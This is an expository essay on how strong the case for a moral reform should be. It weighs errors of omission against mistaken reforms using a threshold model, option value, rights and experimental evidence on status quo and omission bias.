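# Weighing the costs of moral delay against the costs of premature moral reform

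## Wrongs left standing and mistaken reforms

A moral reform is a deliberate change, by law or custom, in what a society forbids, permits or requires on moral grounds. Over the past three centuries, many countries abolished slavery, gave women the vote, stopped punishing people for same-sex relations and began to treat rape within marriage as a crime. Many people now think these reforms came too late. Other reforms turned out to be terrible mistakes, though the people behind them could be just as sincere. A society therefore has to decide, openly or by default, how strong the case for changing a moral rule must be. If it requires a very strong case, it will keep some bad rules too long, but if it accepts a weak one, it will adopt some bad new rules.

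A society commits an error of omission when it leaves in place a practice or norm that is in fact wrong. It commits an error of commission, also called a mistaken reform, when it adopts a moral reform that is in fact a mistake. Neither depends on whether anyone recognizes the error. A slaveholding society commits an error of omission even if nobody in it has yet doubted slavery, and a reform can be a mistake even if everyone supports it.

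Both errors are made by societies rather than individuals. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell likewise focus on changes in individual beliefs mainly where enough people change to alter a social practice. They also distinguish moral progress in the full sense from improvements that happen for other reasons. In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to all free adult men in his territories. This was a clear improvement, but some historians suspect that he wanted taxes and recruits. If so, the edict was deliberate but not a moral reform, because he did not issue it on moral grounds.

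Duelling shows how an error of omission can last even when people recognize it. According to Buchanan and Powell, the custom outlived whatever use it once had, and most people, including most duellists, could see how destructive it was. But a man who refused a challenge on his own faced crippling stigma, so men kept accepting challenges even though nearly everyone would have been glad to see the custom end. Compulsory sterilization is a well-known error of commission. Eugenic propaganda in the United States and elsewhere taught many people to regard it as a duty, on the false premise that "defective" heredity threatened civilization. Once such a reform is in force, keeping it becomes an error of omission.

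### Rules that are too strict and rules that are too lax

Moral reformers often, but not always, want to loosen rules that more cautious people defend. De-moralization is a change in which conduct once considered wrong comes to be considered permissible. Buchanan and Powell call it "proper de-moralization" when the change is right, and their examples include lending money at interest, interracial marriage, premarital sex and some civil disobedience. *Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (2020), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, adds the dissection of corpses, an example taken from Robert Baker's work.

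Buchanan and Powell call the rules that proper de-moralization removes "surplus moral constraints", and they stress that people internalize these rules as well as having them enforced by others. A gay man who has come to believe that his desires are an abomination may still deny himself a partner long after the state has stopped prosecuting gay sex, so repealing the law is only part of the reform. Surplus constraints can also harm a whole economy. Some scholars attribute part of the Middle East's underdevelopment to moral norms against lending for profit.

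Other reforms tighten moral rules through moralization, in which conduct once accepted comes to be considered wrong. Buchanan and Powell list as examples footbinding, duelling, unwanted sexual advances at work, sex with an unwilling spouse, and the burning of cats as public entertainment in sixteenth-century Paris. A campaign against footbinding is a moral reform, and the cautious course in that dispute is to continue permitting footbinding.

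Since a society can go wrong by loosening, by tightening or by leaving things alone, there are four cases.

| | The rule is too strict | The rule is too lax |
|---|---|---|
| Error of omission | Keeping a ban on same-sex relations | Continuing to permit slavery |
| Error of commission | Giving sacred objects a moral standing that costs people dearly | Coming to accept, under Nazi rule, the persecution of Jews |

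Some cases fit more than one category. Duelling was too lax in what it let men do to each other and too strict in what it demanded of a man who had been insulted, and Buchanan and Powell use it as an example of both faults. They acknowledge that their classifications assume a broadly liberal outlook, and a religious conservative would classify some cases differently. But they attribute much of the disagreement between liberals and conservatives to differing views of how reliably anyone can tell a proper de-moralization from an improper one, which is a disagreement about evidence as much as about values.

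### Doing harm and allowing it

"Omission" and "commission" have an older use in the ethics of individual conduct, where the question is whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* begins with a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith's conduct was no worse than Jones's, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that a person needs much stronger reasons to justify doing harm than to justify allowing it, even if an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die are equally bad.

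A society errs by omission when it keeps a wrong rule and by commission when it makes a mistaken change. This distinction differs from the one between doing and allowing harm, as capital punishment shows. Suppose that executions are wrong and a country keeps them. Its error is one of omission, yet the state kills people. Now suppose that executions are justified because each one deters eighteen murders, a figure that *Doing, Allowing, and the State* uses for the sake of argument, and that the country abolishes them. Its error is one of commission, yet the state only allows the extra murders.

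Whether the distinction between doing and allowing applies to governments is disputed. The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule, in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, hold that a sharp distinction between acts and omissions is misleading here because government is a special kind of moral agent. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a column for Bloomberg, calls the failure to discard the traditional distinction itself a very serious error of omission. One argument against the distinction is that a state must act even to avoid doing harm. Protecting people from false conviction, for example, takes rules, monitors and enforcement, all of which cost money. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* answers with the example of a driver who has swerved onto the pavement. He must steer away to avoid killing a pedestrian, but killing the pedestrian would still be something he did.

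That reply seems right, but it gives no general reason to leave old rules alone. Someone who gives extra weight to the harms a state inflicts must also give it to the harms of the state's oldest practices. A court that sends a runaway slave back to his owner does harm, however long the law has been in force.

### A practice on which people disagree

Informed people disagree about whether it is a mistake to keep raising and killing animals for food or would be a mistake to ban it. Those who think animals have strong moral claims believe their society is tolerating an enormous wrong. Those who think the claims are weak worry that a ban would take away livelihoods and a valued part of ordinary life for the sake of beings that are not owed so much. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) illustrates the stakes in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. The United States slaughters about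 a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human being, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, that is morally comparable to killing a million people annually. Careful people doubt both assumptions.

Williams also argues that any society, even one arranged exactly as the reader would like, is probably committing some grave error. Someone who is 95 percent confident, on each of fifteen independent issues, that current practice is not catastrophically wrong has only about a 46 percent chance of being right on all fifteen (0.95 to the fifteenth power). The overall risk is higher when the possible mistakes exclude each other, as with punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. Fifteen mutually exclusive mistakes, each with a 5 percent probability, would leave only a 25 percent chance of having made none.

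The 54 percent figure depends on the assumption that a person's verdicts are independent. Someone's verdicts on punishment, poverty and abortion may all rest on one moral outlook, and if that outlook is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of at least one error could be much nearer 5 percent than 54. The argument also gives no reason to expect one kind of error rather than the other. Some practices on Williams's list are old, but others, such as legal abortion in the United States, were fairly recent reforms, and would be mistaken reforms if they are wrong.

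### The threshold of a medical test

A society cannot simply avoid both errors, and a blood test for a disease illustrates why. Sick people tend to have higher readings than healthy people, but the two groups overlap, and whoever runs the test must pick a cutoff above which a reading counts as positive. As the Merck Manuals' *Distributions of Test Results* explains, lowering the cutoff to miss fewer sick people (false negatives) also flags more healthy ones (false positives). *Foundations of Biomedical Science*, an open textbook from the university librarians' council CAUL, notes that in most cases no perfect cutoff exists.

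Moral rules can be treated like patients in this analogy. A wrong rule corresponds to a sick patient, the reading is the strength of the case against the rule, as well as people can judge it at the time, and a positive result is a decision to reform. A false negative leaves a wrong rule in place, which is an error of omission, and a false positive changes a rule that was not wrong, which is an error of commission.

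In a hypothetical society, campaigners challenge 100 rules, of which 40 are wrong and 60 are sound. The arguments against the wrong rules are stronger on average, but some arguments against sound rules are stronger than some against wrong ones. Under a demanding standard of proof, the society reforms 20 of the wrong rules and 3 of the sound ones, which makes 20 errors of omission and 3 of commission. Under a looser standard, it reforms 32 of the wrong rules and 15 of the sound ones, which makes 8 errors of omission and 15 of commission. The total is 23 both times. The society cannot choose a standard by counting errors, because the choice depends on how serious each error is, and that needs its own formula.

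Criminal courts face the same choice. With a lower standard of proof, they convict more of the guilty and more of the innocent. Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer is an opinion about where to set the cutoff. Much of the argument between moral conservatives and moral reformers is also about where to set the cutoff, although they usually present it as a disagreement about a particular rule.

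The analogy has limits. The tradeoff holds only for evidence of a given quality. Better evidence separates the two groups more clearly and can reduce both errors, which is one reason Williams wants societies to treat intellectual progress as an urgent moral priority. A doctor can also often confirm a result with a biopsy, whereas a society has only further experience and argument. These do help, and Buchanan and Powell suggest that people judge a de-moralization more reliably in retrospect, when they can see whether the disasters its opponents predicted (from interracial marriage, say, or in vitro fertilization) happened.

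A more troubling difference is that a bad rule can distort the evidence used to judge it. Buchanan and Powell point out that when a society bars women from all but rudimentary schooling and keeps them in menial work, everyday experience appears to confirm the belief used to justify the bar, that women are less capable. A seemingly neutral standard of evidence will therefore tend to miss the injustices that silence their victims most thoroughly. This is a reason to accept a weaker-looking case for reform when the people a rule harms have had little chance to speak. The standard should not be low everywhere, though, because distortion can also make the case for a mistaken reform look stronger, as eugenic propaganda did.

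### Two senses of "premature"

People call a reform premature for two reasons. One is that it is mistaken in content, meaning that the old rule was better and fuller inquiry would have shown this, but the society did not wait for it. That is an ordinary error of commission. The other is that the reform is right in content but comes too early to last, because opponents reverse it or people evade it until it has little effect. Such an untimely reform is not an error of commission as defined here, though it can still do a good deal of harm.

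Buchanan and Powell offer a borderline case. Some societies stigmatize unmarried women who have children, and the stigma seriously harms those women. But where unmarried mothers get no support and many poor women have no prospect of a marriage that would improve their lives, the norm might, depending on the facts, leave women as a class better off in the long run. Trying to abolish it there might not be progress, even if abolishing it would plainly be right in a society that supported unmarried mothers.

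One way to sort cases of this kind is to imagine that the reform holds. If women in that society would be worse off even then, the reform is mistaken for that society at that time, whatever its merits elsewhere. If they would be better off, but neighbours and officials would soon bring the old rule back, the reform is untimely. Reformers who doubt the content of a reform should inquire further into the rule, while those who doubt only its timing should work on the surrounding conditions, and more debate about whether the rule is wrong may add nothing.

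### The assumption that some moral views are better

All of this assumes that some moral views are better than others, but not that anyone now knows which ones are better or that moral truths exist independently of human thought. Buchanan and Powell treat every current moral judgment as provisional, and they describe this stance as compatible with both realist and nonrealist theories of ethics. The problem still arises, for instance, for a constructivist who takes the valid norms to be those that an ideal process of reasoning would produce. Actual reasoning always falls short of the ideal, so a society can still keep or adopt rules that better reasoning would reject.

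Williams addresses his argument to fellow moral realists and expects that people who recognize no morality beyond the views of individuals and societies will find nothing in it to worry about. Relativists have less reason to worry than realists, but they still have some. Even if a society's own values are the final standard, its rules can fall short of them, as when people who profess equality deny it to some group for no reason they could defend. Its rules can also rest on false beliefs about the world. The case for compulsory sterilization depended on bad biology, so a relativist can call it a mistake without appealing to any moral fact.

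Someone who rejects even these standards has no basis for speaking of moral error, but still has to choose between haste and delay. People will still suffer under rules they come to hate, and they will regret some of the changes they make and have to work to reverse them. Such a person can weigh haste against delay by what people want now and are likely to want later, which is a narrower question but still a hard one.

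## Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of acting

Some moral errors can do far more damage than others, so a society deciding how strong a case for reform to demand has to estimate the harm each error would do. A small decision model can illustrate how these estimates fit together, but it can't replace judgment, because its numbers are hypothetical and nobody can measure the real quantities precisely.

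### A model of the choice

Suppose a country is debating whether to ban boxing. Supporters think it is wrong to let people damage each other's brains to entertain a crowd. Opponents think adults are entitled to take the risk, and that a ban would destroy a sport that gives many young people discipline and a way out of poverty. The country can ban boxing now, or wait until inquiry and debate have settled the question and ban it then if the supporters are right.

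Let p be the probability that the practice is wrong and the reform right. In that case, waiting is an error of omission. If the practice does harm D each year and the country waits w years, the delay does harm Dw. Some delays also do permanent harm, L. For example, if a state punishes children for speaking a minority language at school and ends the policy after sixty years, hardly anyone may still speak the language. The total harm from waiting is then Dw + L.

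With probability 1 − p, the reform is a mistake. Waiting then costs nothing, because the country learns that the old rule was sound and keeps it. Reforming now is an error of commission that costs C a year for the r years until the country discovers and reverses it. A mistaken reform can also do permanent harm, K. For example, repealing a compulsory sterilization law does not restore the fertility of people already sterilized. The full cost of a mistaken reform is Cr + K.

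Weighting each cost by its probability, the country should reform now if

p(Dw + L) > (1 − p)(Cr + K)

which is the same as requiring that

p > (Cr + K) / (Cr + K + Dw + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the lowest confidence at which reforming now makes sense. It depends only on the ratio between the two costs. If a mistaken reform would be R times as bad as the delay, the threshold is R / (1 + R), which is one half if the two errors are equally bad and two thirds if the mistaken reform is twice as bad. A rough estimate of how many times worse one error would be is enough to use this, without putting the harms into money.

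The table gives four cases. In all of them D and C are both 10, in arbitrary units, and L is 0.

| Years of waiting (w) | Years until a mistaken reform ends (r) | Permanent harm of a mistaken reform (K) | Cost of waiting, if the reform is right | Cost of reforming now, if it is a mistake | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 4 | 100 | 50 | 140 | 0.74 |
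| 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 |

In the top row, a mistaken ban would last twice as long as the wait, so the country should adopt the ban only if it is at least twice as likely to be right as wrong. If the country could discover and repeal a mistaken ban within four years, the threshold would fall to 0.44, and the ban would be worth adopting even if it were slightly more likely to be wrong than right. (This requires r to be less than w, which is possible only if living under the ban produces evidence faster than debate would.) The threshold rises to 0.74 if a mistaken ban would also do permanent harm of 100, perhaps because the trainers would leave and the sport would never recover. In the bottom row, a mistake is again easy to undo, but the question will be settled within a year, so waiting does so little harm that the country should act now only if it is at least 80 percent confident that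 the ban is right.

Someone who puts p at 0.6 should therefore support an immediate ban in the second case and wait in the other three. Two people can agree that boxing is probably wrong and still disagree about banning it this year if only one of them expects a mistaken ban to be easy to repeal.

### Two judgments inside one probability

In practice, p combines two judgments. In *Social Reform in a Complex World*, the philosopher Jacob Barrett (2020) points out that evaluating a reform always means predicting its outcome and then judging how just that outcome is. To assess a minimum wage, for example, one has to predict its effects on unemployment, prices and incomes before asking whether those effects would make society more just. Barrett leaves readers to supply their own standard of justice and concentrates on prediction, which he thinks is very hard.

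A ban on boxing might end the fights, or it might move them to warehouses with no doctor present. Someone might be 90 percent sure that a society should not tolerate boxing, but only 70 percent sure that a ban would reduce the harm. Multiplying these gives a p of about 0.63, which is below the 0.67 in the top row of the table. People who feel strongly that a practice is wrong can easily overlook the chance that a ban would not reduce the harm.

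Barrett also stresses that the effect of one rule depends on the others around it. Two changes that would each improve matters alone can do harm together, so p for one reform may change once a country adopts another. Reforms can also cause lock-in, where a change blocks later changes, often because it creates groups with an interest in keeping it. If a mistaken reform creates such groups, r is longer than its designers expected.

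### When waiting settles nothing

In the model, w years of waiting always settle the question, which is optimistic. If each five-year period has only an even chance of settling it, the average wait is ten years and the threshold in the top row falls from 0.67 to 0.50. A society that expects to learn less by waiting has less reason to wait.

In the extreme case, the society never learns anything and never undoes anything. Either error would then last indefinitely, so one-off harms such as L and K become negligible, and the society should reform if the probability that the reform is right exceeds C / (C + D). If a year of the standing wrong (D) would be as bad as a year of the mistaken reform (C), the society should reform whenever the reform is more likely right than wrong. If the standing wrong would be nine times as bad, it should reform whenever that probability exceeds 10 percent.

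The threshold is also C / (C + D) in a society that learns quickly, as long as it would learn equally quickly with or without the reform. Suppose that either five years of debate or five years of a ban would settle the boxing question, and that the country could then repeal a mistaken ban at once and without lasting damage. Then w equals r, K and L are zero, and the prospect of learning gives the country no extra reason to wait. It would have such a reason only if repeal would be delayed after the mistake was discovered, or if the mistake would leave permanent harm.

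How much a society can expect to learn by waiting depends on the kind of question. Doctors could probably establish within a decade or so how many boxers develop brain disease and how much protection better rules would give them. But people may still disagree in a century about whether adults should be allowed to sell their health for other people's entertainment. Delay is most useful when the disagreement is largely about facts and someone is investigating them. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1985) notes that information usually takes resources to gather and arrives only if someone acts to get it. A legislature that shelves a proposal and commissions no research may know no more ten years later, having lost 10D by waiting.

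### Option value

Economists use the term option value for the advantage of waiting when a reform would be hard to reverse. It is the worth of keeping a choice open while more is learned. The idea, which environmental economists often call quasi-option value, goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Arrow and Fisher imagined a choice between preserving a virgin redwood forest and opening it to clear-cutting. Authorities that preserve the forest this year can still log it later, but they cannot get it back once it is logged. If they are unsure what the forest is worth and expect to find out, they should count the loss of that choice as one of the costs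 of logging.

An ordinary cost-benefit calculation misses this cost because it averages over the uncertain future and compares the totals. Suppose that a reform would be permanent, that five years of inquiry would settle whether it is right, and that a country puts p at 0.7 and looks fifty years ahead. D and C are again 10. Reforming now has an expected cost of 150, from a 30 percent chance of a mistake costing 500. Waiting five years, learning nothing and then reforming has an expected cost of 170, made up of 35 for the delay and 135 for the remaining 45 years of a possible mistake. A country that compared only these two figures would reform at once. But if the inquiry settles the question, the country will reform after five years only if the reform is right, so the expected cost of waiting is 35. The difference between 170 and 35 is the option value, and here it makes waiting the better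 choice.

Counting option value would not reverse every decision. If the country were 95 percent confident, reforming now would have an expected cost of 25, while waiting would cost 47.5 even with the answer guaranteed at the end. The option value would still be positive, at 22.5, but the country should reform now, even though it could never undo the reform. Fisher and Hanemann make this point in reply to their critic A. Myrick Freeman, who they thought had confused option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had written that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which people then weigh against its costs in the usual way, but does not rule the action out.

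Waiting can be worth something even if the uncertainty never goes away. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, models a policy to cut pollution whose entire cost is unrecoverable. Information about the harm arrives continually, but future harm is always uncertain. Under an ordinary calculation, the government should act once the avoided harm is worth the cost. In Pindyck's model, the harm must reach that level multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1. Greater uncertainty lowers γ and so raises the threshold, which is 1.5 times the ordinary level when γ is 3 and three times the ordinary level when γ is 1.5.

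Arrow, Fisher and Henry established their result for simple cases, such as all-or-nothing choices. Many moral reforms come in degrees. A country could, for example, ban professional boxing but not amateur boxing. Some later economists thought the result often fails for such choices. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue that it holds widely and that the two real exceptions they discuss are rather special.

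### When option value does not favour waiting

Fisher's general statement, which Sunstein quotes, assigns option value to whichever alternative is reversible. That may well be the reform, though opponents of a reform sometimes cite option value as though it always supported the existing rule. If a country doubts whether capital punishment is right, that doubt is a reason to suspend executions now, because the country can resume them later but cannot revive the people it executes in the meantime.

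Acting and waiting often both have irreversible effects. Pindyck explains that in environmental policy, making power stations install filters imposes unrecoverable costs, which is a reason to wait, but acting early prevents damage that might be permanent, which is a reason to hurry. He reports that in a model by Charles Kolstad, the prospect of faster learning favours cutting pollution early if the policy's costs are recoverable, but has an ambiguous effect if at least some of them are not. Similarly, a school system that switches to teaching in a minority language may spend money it cannot recover, while one that waits may lose the last fluent speakers.

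Option value also disappears if there is nothing to learn. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) uses the two-period version of the model to conclude that an option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. If a society can learn only by acting, the case for at least some action is stronger, as Fisher and Hanemann concede to Freeman. They think this is uncommon in environmental decisions, where biologists can study a forest without cutting it down. It may be more common in moral reform, since people cannot fully learn from debate how they would live under a rule that nobody has tried.

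Even when there is something to learn, waiting may not be worthwhile. Sunstein says of climate change that a policy of waiting and learning makes sense only if little is lost in the meantime. Delay also sometimes means missing a window of opportunity, as the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. A sympathetic government may lose the next election, and then the actual wait, w, may be thirty years when reformers had planned on five.

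The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, reports that the financial literature suggests option value can be large relative to the resources being committed, but that estimates for environmental decisions are much harder to find. One of the few comes from a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to count benefits to people in other countries. A survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. The compensation respondents implicitly wanted for giving up a year of further learning was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result transfers directly to moral questions, but the Costa Rican one suggests that a society that has badly misjudged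 D, for instance by leaving out some of the victims, will not make up for it by considering option value carefully.

### Harms that fall on different people

When a society postpones a reform, some people usually bear the risk for the benefit of others, unlike a patient who postpones an operation for her own sake. While a slaveholding society deliberates, the slaves suffer all of the cost of waiting (D), and if abolition were somehow a mistake, the owners would suffer most of the cost of acting (C). Adding C and D together as though one person bore both hides this difference.

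One reply is to give more weight to harms that fall on people who are already badly off. If the society counts each unit of D twice, the threshold in the top row of the table drops from 0.67 to 0.50. The objection also applies to keeping the old rule, which imposes a risk on its victims without their consent, so it cannot be a reason to prefer delay in general. The weights do not address the fact that the people who choose w are seldom the people who suffer D. A legislature of slave owners, for example, will find five more years of study reasonable. A society can partly correct for this by asking whether its decision makers would accept the same delay if the rule harmed them.

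### Rights and expected benefit

Many people think it is wrong to weigh a right against expected benefits. On their view, if slavery violates the rights of slaves, a legislature should free them without asking whether Dw + L is greater than the cost of disrupting the economy.

The formula partly accommodates this objection, because it counts the owners' losses and the disruption only in C and K, which apply if abolition is a mistake. For a legislature that is certain that slavery violates rights, p = 1, so the expected cost of reforming is zero and the legislature should act at once, however large C and K are. The objection therefore concerns only cases of doubt, where it has real force. If a mistaken reform would cost more than 99 times as much as the delay, the formula implies that even someone who is 99 percent sure that the practice violates people's rights should wait. Someone who believes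 in rights may reasonably find that intolerable, especially if the cost on the other side is only money.

A rule against ever risking the violation of a right would not work either, because there is often a risk on both sides. If a fetus has a right to life, permitting abortion means tolerating the killing of beings with rights, and if it has no such right, banning abortion violates the rights of women. No abortion law avoids both risks. Similarly, almost everyone agrees that an innocent person has a right not to be punished, but criminal courts still convict on evidence that leaves some doubt, because otherwise they could hardly convict anyone.

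A defender of rights can answer that courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt without calculating that standard from the costs of crime, and do not relax it when prisons are cheap. A society could treat moral reforms the same way, with a demanding fixed standard wherever a mistake would violate a right. This keeps a threshold for p but sets it on different grounds. The model can approximate this standard by multiplying any harm that violates a right by a large factor, which can call for much more caution or much more haste. With a factor of 10, the threshold in the top row rises to 0.95 if only the mistaken reform would violate rights, and falls to 0.17 if only the existing practice does.

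So the objection to simply adding up gains and losses is sound when one error would violate rights and the other would merely be expensive. In those cases the right should largely determine the threshold. When both errors might violate rights, people still have to compare how likely and how grave each violation would be.

### Disagreement about what counts as harm

The two sides in a moral dispute often disagree about what is harmful. Some opponents of assisted suicide count every assisted death as a grave loss, while supporters count many of them as a mercy. The two sides may seem unable ever to agree on a value for D or C.

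They may agree more than it seems, because D and C are conditional. D is the yearly harm a practice does if its critics are right, so people who think the critics are wrong can still estimate it. A pig farmer who is confident that pigs have no strong moral claims can accept that, if they did, the yearly slaughter would be an enormous wrong. The farmer will then say that p is tiny, and the two sides can argue about whether that confidence is justified.

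Comparing the sizes of the harms is harder, since each comes from a different moral view. It helps if both views value some of the same things. Whether or not pigs have strong moral claims, it is bad for farming families to lose their livelihoods, so people on both sides can ask how many lost livelihoods would be as bad as the wrong they disagree about. Sometimes there is no such common measure. Sunstein describes a sense in which goods such as an endangered species or a friendship are incommensurable: people value them in a different way from money, but not as infinitely valuable. The loss of something sacred may be incommensurable in this sense with a loss of personal freedom.

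In such cases it is more honest to give a range than a single number. Suppose that w equals r, that there is no permanent harm, and that C is known only to be between a quarter of D and four times D. The threshold is then between 0.2 and 0.8. The model cannot settle the choice for someone who puts p at 0.5, but it can for someone who puts it at 0.9 or 0.1.

### Biased estimates of p

The hardest objection to answer is that p is a moral judgment, and the people who make it may share the prejudices that keep a wrong in place. Most members of a slaveholding society would have given abolition a low probability of being right, so the formula would have favored waiting. Bias can also make p too high, as it did for people who believed eugenic propaganda. Option value does not correct for these biases, since a society that expects its inquiries to confirm what it already believes will see little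 point in conducting them.

The model cannot correct a bad input, but using it requires people to state how confident they need to be. If a standing wrong would do 100 units of harm a year, and the other numbers are as in the top row of the table, the threshold is 0.17. A defender of the practice then has to be more than 83 percent sure that the reform is a mistake. Many defenders of slavery would have claimed that much confidence, but people who are comfortable with a practice and have never examined the case against it may hesitate to.

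Some of the other quantities are also easier to estimate fairly than p. People who disagree bitterly about whether a practice is wrong can often agree on how many people or animals it affects and how hard a new law would be to repeal. If the threshold is very low or very high, even a heavily biased estimate of p may fall on the correct side of it. But if the threshold is near the middle, a modest bias is enough to reverse the decision, so the society needs a way to test its judgment for bias before relying on the estimate.

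## Status quo bias and the reversal test

Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing one. A country that keeps driving on the left because switching would be expensive and dangerous is not biased, since those are good reasons. If people judge existing rules too kindly, they will put p too low, and their society will take too long to correct wrongs.

### Experiments on status quo bias

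In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. One question asked students to choose among four ways of splitting a safety budget between cars and highways. Some students were told that one of the splits was already in use, and others were not. Spending 70 percent of the money on cars was the choice of 18 percent of students when no current split was mentioned and 52 percent when it was the current split. These groups were small (28 and 48 students), and the gap was smaller in many other questions, but most options were chosen more often when presented as the existing choice.

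Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled all the questions and estimated that an option's share of the vote is about 0.83 times its share in a neutral setting, plus 0.17 if it is the existing option. Two options that would split the vote evenly in a neutral setting would therefore split it 59 to 41 if one were already in place.

Another question was closer to the way societies set many moral rules, because students answered it by choosing a point on a scale. They acted as a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers. All of them read the same figures about what each side needed, but the previous commissioner's allocation to the town varied between 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 acre-feet. On average, students gave the town 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet respectively. A student might reasonably have taken the previous allocation as evidence of what works, but the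 experiment still suggests that people's idea of the best value moves toward whatever value they inherit.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, calculated that the original study had too few participants to measure its effects reliably. In preregistered replications, they put two of its questions to 311 Americans online, and four to another 316 a year later. They found the bias in the questions about the safety budget, investments and job offers, but little sign of it in a question about the colour of a new car. One explanation they consider is that changing the colour is free and its result is predictable, while a new job might involve costs and risks the question does not mention. If so, some of the apparent bias in the other questions is ordinary caution.

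Evidence from outside the laboratory has a similar weakness. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including their current one. According to Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, 60.2 percent of the customers with reliable service put their own service first, and only 5.7 percent preferred the other group's service at rates 30 percent lower. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3 percent put their own first and 5.8 percent preferred the reliable service at rates 30 percent higher.

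The two groups differed little in income or electricity use, so it is hard to believe that most customers happened to have the service that suited them. But people who live with frequent power cuts may learn to cope with them, and Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

A law can create the preference that people later cite in its defence. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of car insurance in two American states. Pennsylvania gave drivers a full right to sue unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75 percent kept it. New Jersey gave drivers a limited right unless they paid more for the full one, and only 20 percent paid. So most people's approval of an existing rule is weaker evidence for it than if they had chosen it from a list.

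None of the choices Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied was about a moral rule. They found that status quo bias weakens as a person's preference gets stronger, which suggests that it affects people with firm moral convictions least and the undecided most. But they expected the bias to be stronger in real decisions than in their experiments, because outside the laboratory people have habits and public commitments, belong to groups that press them to conform, and may not notice that there is a decision to make. All of these conditions existed in slaveholding societies.

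### Omission bias

Keeping an old rule usually means doing nothing, so omission bias can also protect it. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting, when no moral constraint explains the difference.

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 53 students about a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but kills some children through side effects. The students stated the highest death rate from side effects that a government should accept in a compulsory programme. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 saves lives overall, but 57 percent set the limit between 1 and 8, and 23 percent would accept no deaths. Only 9 percent would accept 9 or more. When told that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47 percent accepted a rate of 9.

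Some of the cautious students may not have been biased. They objected that a government may not force parents to give a child something that could be lethal, which is a moral constraint, whether or not it is sound. The size of the effect depends on the question. Ritov and Baron describe an earlier experiment in which people chose between leaving a disease untreated, with a 20 percent chance of death, and a treatment that had a 15 percent chance of killing the patient. Refusals to avoid responsibility for causing deaths made up only 13 percent of cases.

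Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, cite Connolly and Reb's objection that vaccination is too complicated a case and that researchers should offer people a simple choice instead of asking them to balance probabilities. They therefore repeated an older experiment with everyday stories. In one, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. Each of the 313 participants read only one version of a story. Those who read about the recommendation judged the player's conduct more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation. But they also thought that he intended the harm more and did more to cause it, and those beliefs are legitimate reasons to judge him more harshly.

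*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples, estimates the average omission bias at 0.45 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77 and some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger when people judged morality or blame than when they made decisions themselves. A legislator may therefore feel little omission bias herself but still expect voters to blame her more for a mistaken reform than for leaving an old wrong in place.

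Omission bias can favour a new rule over the old one. Ritov and Baron report that, in scenarios where someone had to act to prevent a change, people tended to prefer inaction to preserving the status quo. If a court strikes down an old law and the legislature has to vote to restore it, the bias may protect the reform.

### The reversal test

These studies give a reason to suspect bias in general, but they cannot show that a particular person's defence of a particular rule is biased. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to find out. It considers a hypothetical, medically safe way of raising human intelligence. Many people expect that this would do more harm than good, for example because cleverer people would get bored more easily or build deadlier weapons. Bostrom and Ord suggest asking those people whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence. Most would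 say no, which commits them to the view that the present level of intelligence happens to be better than anything slightly above or below it.

The reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall. If they think that changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad overall, it is up to them to explain why the present value cannot be improved on. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

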